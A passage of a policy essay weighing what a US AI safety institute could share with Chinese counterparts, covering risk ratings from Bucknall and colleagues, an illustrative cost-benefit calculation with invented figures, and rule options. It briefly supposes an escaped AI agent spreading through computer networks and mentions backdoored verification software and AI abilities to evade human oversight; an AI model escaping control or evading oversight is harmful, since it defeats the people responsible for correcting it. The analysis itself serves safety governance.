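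The last objection is that a rule without a waiver cannot adapt. A supporter of the rule might answer that a president could use a waiver as a bargaining chip with Beijing, like the trade finding in S. 3952. Congress can also amend the law, but Commerce took five years to correct its Huawei rules even though it didn't need Congress to do so. A waiver that required notice to Congress would be harder to trade away quietly. It would still work poorly if officials first used it in an emergency, without having met their counterparts. RAND makes a similar point about warhead locks, where earlier contact between experts helped cooperation with Moscow.

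### How Bucknall and colleagues rank four areas

The paper has 22 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped lead the Singapore Consensus. They give four reasons why rivals sometimes cooperate on strategic technology. A danger may be too great for any state to control alone, the state that is ahead may benefit from giving something away, both sides may want fewer misunderstandings, or a project may cost too much for either side alone.

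They then ask what could go wrong, and identify four risks:

- The research could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- The rival could gain more than the sharer does.
- The work could expose other secrets. A study of AI attacks on a country's computer networks, for example, might require a description of those networks.
- A partner could misuse its access, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

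| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

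Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They are the most suitable knowledge to share with a rival because they mostly record what is already widely known. The remaining danger is political, since governments and companies use standards to favour themselves, though Bucknall and colleagues consider Chinese misuse of standards bodies "more the exception than the rule".

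Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Both sides can agree beforehand on what the check will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how its security works. A partner might also build a hidden flaw into the checking software so that it could fake compliance later. To reduce that risk, the developers could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws.

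Evaluations are riskier to share, mainly because testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons requires specialist knowledge that a partner could learn. Joint testing may also give the partner access to the model. But some evaluation work is much safer to share, such as testing whether a model produces false or biased content, or detecting when test questions have leaked into its training data.

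Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. A partner could use a computing cluster meant for safety research to train a military model, or could tamper with the cluster. Sharing testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, is much less risky.

These ratings are the authors' judgements, and the paper does not weigh the benefits of each area. Protocols are safe to share partly because they contain little that is new, which also limits what anyone can learn from them. The evaluation rating is too broad to guide CAISI because it covers both a comparison of time limits and a set of questions about pathogens. The four risks are more useful as a checklist for a single project. No author lists a Chinese institution, so the paper may also miss what Chinese researchers would consider too sensitive to share.

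### Where other work agrees and disagrees

Later work has mostly built on the paper without testing its ratings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites it to support cooperation on certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. This goes slightly further than the paper's own conclusion, which treats evaluations as one of the harder areas for cooperation.

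In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues go further and say that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Their priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents, shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, and methods for removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, which suggests broad agreement. But Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both the 2025 paper and the 2026 edition, so the edition is not independent confirmation of the paper.

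RAND's commentary, published three months before the paper, is more cautious. It accepts talks on risk management, incident reporting and how to run an institute, but suggests avoiding technical cooperation, such as research into how models work internally. This research usually aims to improve safety, but a few discoveries have inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips. RAND therefore agrees with Bucknall and colleagues on protocols but would probably disagree with them on verification, because it is technical.

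*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists verifying claims about AI systems as an unsolved technical problem. The two countries could study verification together now, but they could not yet rely on the results to police an agreement.

In some areas, Chinese, American and British testers may already know much the same things. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations are converging with American and British ones. If so, an exchange about basic methods would give away less but also teach the Chinese testers less.

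*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the areas where the two countries' concerns overlap. However, a subject isn't necessarily safe to discuss just because both countries worry about it. Both governments fear biological weapons, for example, but neither should want the other's most detailed tests to circulate.

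### A calculation with invented numbers

From the sharer's point of view, sharing pays when the reduction in its expected accident losses exceeds the expected harm from any capability the rival gains:

(fall in accident probability × loss from an accident) > (chance that the rival gains a harmful capability × loss if it does)

The chance on the right should cover only capabilities that the rival would not soon have gained anyway. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the reasoning works for the United States.

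| | Incident warning | Safeguard method | Biological test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident probability without sharing | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Accident probability with sharing | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |
| American loss from an accident | $5 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| **Expected benefit** | **$300 million** | **$500 million** | **$200 million** |
| Chance that the rival gains a harmful capability | 2% | 10% | 0.5% |
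| American loss if it does | $2 billion | $2 billion | $200 billion |
| **Expected harm** | **$40 million** | **$200 million** | **$1 billion** |
| Does sharing pay? | Yes | Yes | No |

#### The incident warning

Suppose an American AI agent has escaped and is spreading through Chinese computers towards American ones. Warning Beijing is clearly worthwhile if there is only a 2% chance that the warning makes China speed up its AI research. If that chance were above 15%, the expected harm would exceed $300 million and the warning would no longer be worthwhile.

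*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models two competing companies, one of which finds proof of a danger and can publish a warning. If it does, defenders reduce the risk, but the competitor may infer that the company is ahead and bring forward its own research. Companies with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Because the competitor knows this, it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than a compulsory report.

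In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a competitor's acceleration raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk on average if the competitor accelerates in response less than 75% of the time. With a moderate reward for reporting, the competitor accelerates 61% of the time, and overall risk falls slightly. With a reward almost twice as large, the competitor always accelerates, and overall risk rises. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce risk in the model, because a company that shares the danger would otherwise stay silent.

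Ding then adds a confidential channel to defenders, hidden from the competitor. Public warnings now cause acceleration only 8% of the time, and the overall reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large, even though confidential reports do less to prevent accidents than public ones.

The US–China channel is different because its warnings would go to the rival's own government, which could pass them to Chinese developers. American officials could limit what those developers learn by leaving out how well the model performs. A warning would also reveal less if the agent had already broken into Chinese systems, because the break-in itself would have shown much of what the agent can do.

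#### The safeguard method

Suppose CAISI knows a way to make open-weight models much harder to misuse. Sharing it is worthwhile if Chinese companies keep using their models as they do now. If they respond by using the safer models for riskier tasks, the accident probability might fall only from 3% to 2.7%. The benefit would then be $150 million, less than the $200 million expected harm from sharing.

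The method's complexity also matters, as it did with warhead locks, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). CAISI could explain a simple filter for training data in a short document. Sharing a method that worked only after weeks of joint adjustment would reveal far more, and the 10% estimate for the chance of harm might then be too low.

#### The biological test set

With these numbers, CAISI should not share the test set. This result assumes that the questions themselves teach something dangerous. Researchers often avoid this problem by testing similar but harmless procedures, such as growing low-risk bacteria, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a test set based on such procedures cut the expected benefit to $150 million but reduced the chance of harm to 0.05%, the expected harm would be $100 million and sharing would be worthwhile.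 CAISI would still need legal advice, because the report warns that even research on AI and weapons can risk breaking security laws or treaties.

#### When a rival's progress is not a loss

The calculation treats any capability the rival gains as harmful to the United States. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes an exception in which two states are very hostile and the weaker one is close behind. The weaker state may cut corners to get ahead, so the shared risk can fall if it catches up. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the other state agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. An abstract model would persuade few American officials to help China catch up. But the pact model suggests that CAISI should ask what it could get in return for sharing, which the calculation leaves out.

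### Rules between a ban and open exchange

Congress could write a list of permitted subjects. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, drew up such a list, *Topics for Track IIs*, for unofficial talks between experts. It includes ways to detect dangerous behaviour by AI systems and to keep several systems safe when they interact. It also includes technical details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned AI evade human oversight. RAND would probably consider those details too risky to share.

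A list would have to name kinds of information, because a single subject can include both harmless and very sensitive information. Under incident reporting, for example, Thurnherr would share definitions of AI incidents with the Network by default but would normally withhold reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, since a detailed report could help someone steal a model. Incident definitions are a good first entry, because Bucknall and colleagues also favour work on them and RAND supports talks on incident reporting. The commerce secretary could be allowed to add entries after notifying Congress, to keep the list current.

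A waiver would cover cases that nobody had thought to list. The secretary could approve a particular exchange after consulting the intelligence agencies, and tell Congress what CAISI would share, with whom and why. Congress could receive this notice 30 days before a planned workshop, as under the Wolf Amendment, but if an AI agent had escaped, the notice would have to come afterwards, perhaps within two days. The law should require the secretary to weigh benefits against risks, rather than apply the Wolf Amendment's "no risk" test.

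Under a publication-only rule, CAISI could give a Chinese institute only what it had published. This would be the easiest rule to enforce, and it would suit protocols, testing software and many safeguard methods. It would not work for warnings that were urgent or revealed an unfixed flaw, because attackers would read them too. It would also prevent the kind of private questions and answers that helped Singapore find its mistake in the Network's first joint test.

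A third country could host the exchange instead. Singapore's 2026 conference brought together people from CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the EU's AI Office and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, but its list of contributors includes nobody from CAISI. A host can choose a safe agenda and spare both governments the politics of a bilateral meeting, but dangerous information would still be dangerous to share there. Congress would also have to add an exemption to H.R. 9363 for such events.

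A country excluded from one project can still make agreements on another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led project to develop advanced AI that would probably exclude adversaries but could become the main place for monitoring and verifying agreements with them. CAISI could keep China out of joint tests while helping to verify a specific agreement with it.

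A host might eventually run tests whose questions stay secret. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of secure computing environments that protect test data. A Chinese company could load its model into such an environment in Singapore, CAISI could load its questions, and each side would receive only a score. Both would have to trust the hardware and agree on who could inspect it. They would do better to start with mathematics questions than with biological ones, because a leak of mathematics questions would do no harm beyond spoiling the test.
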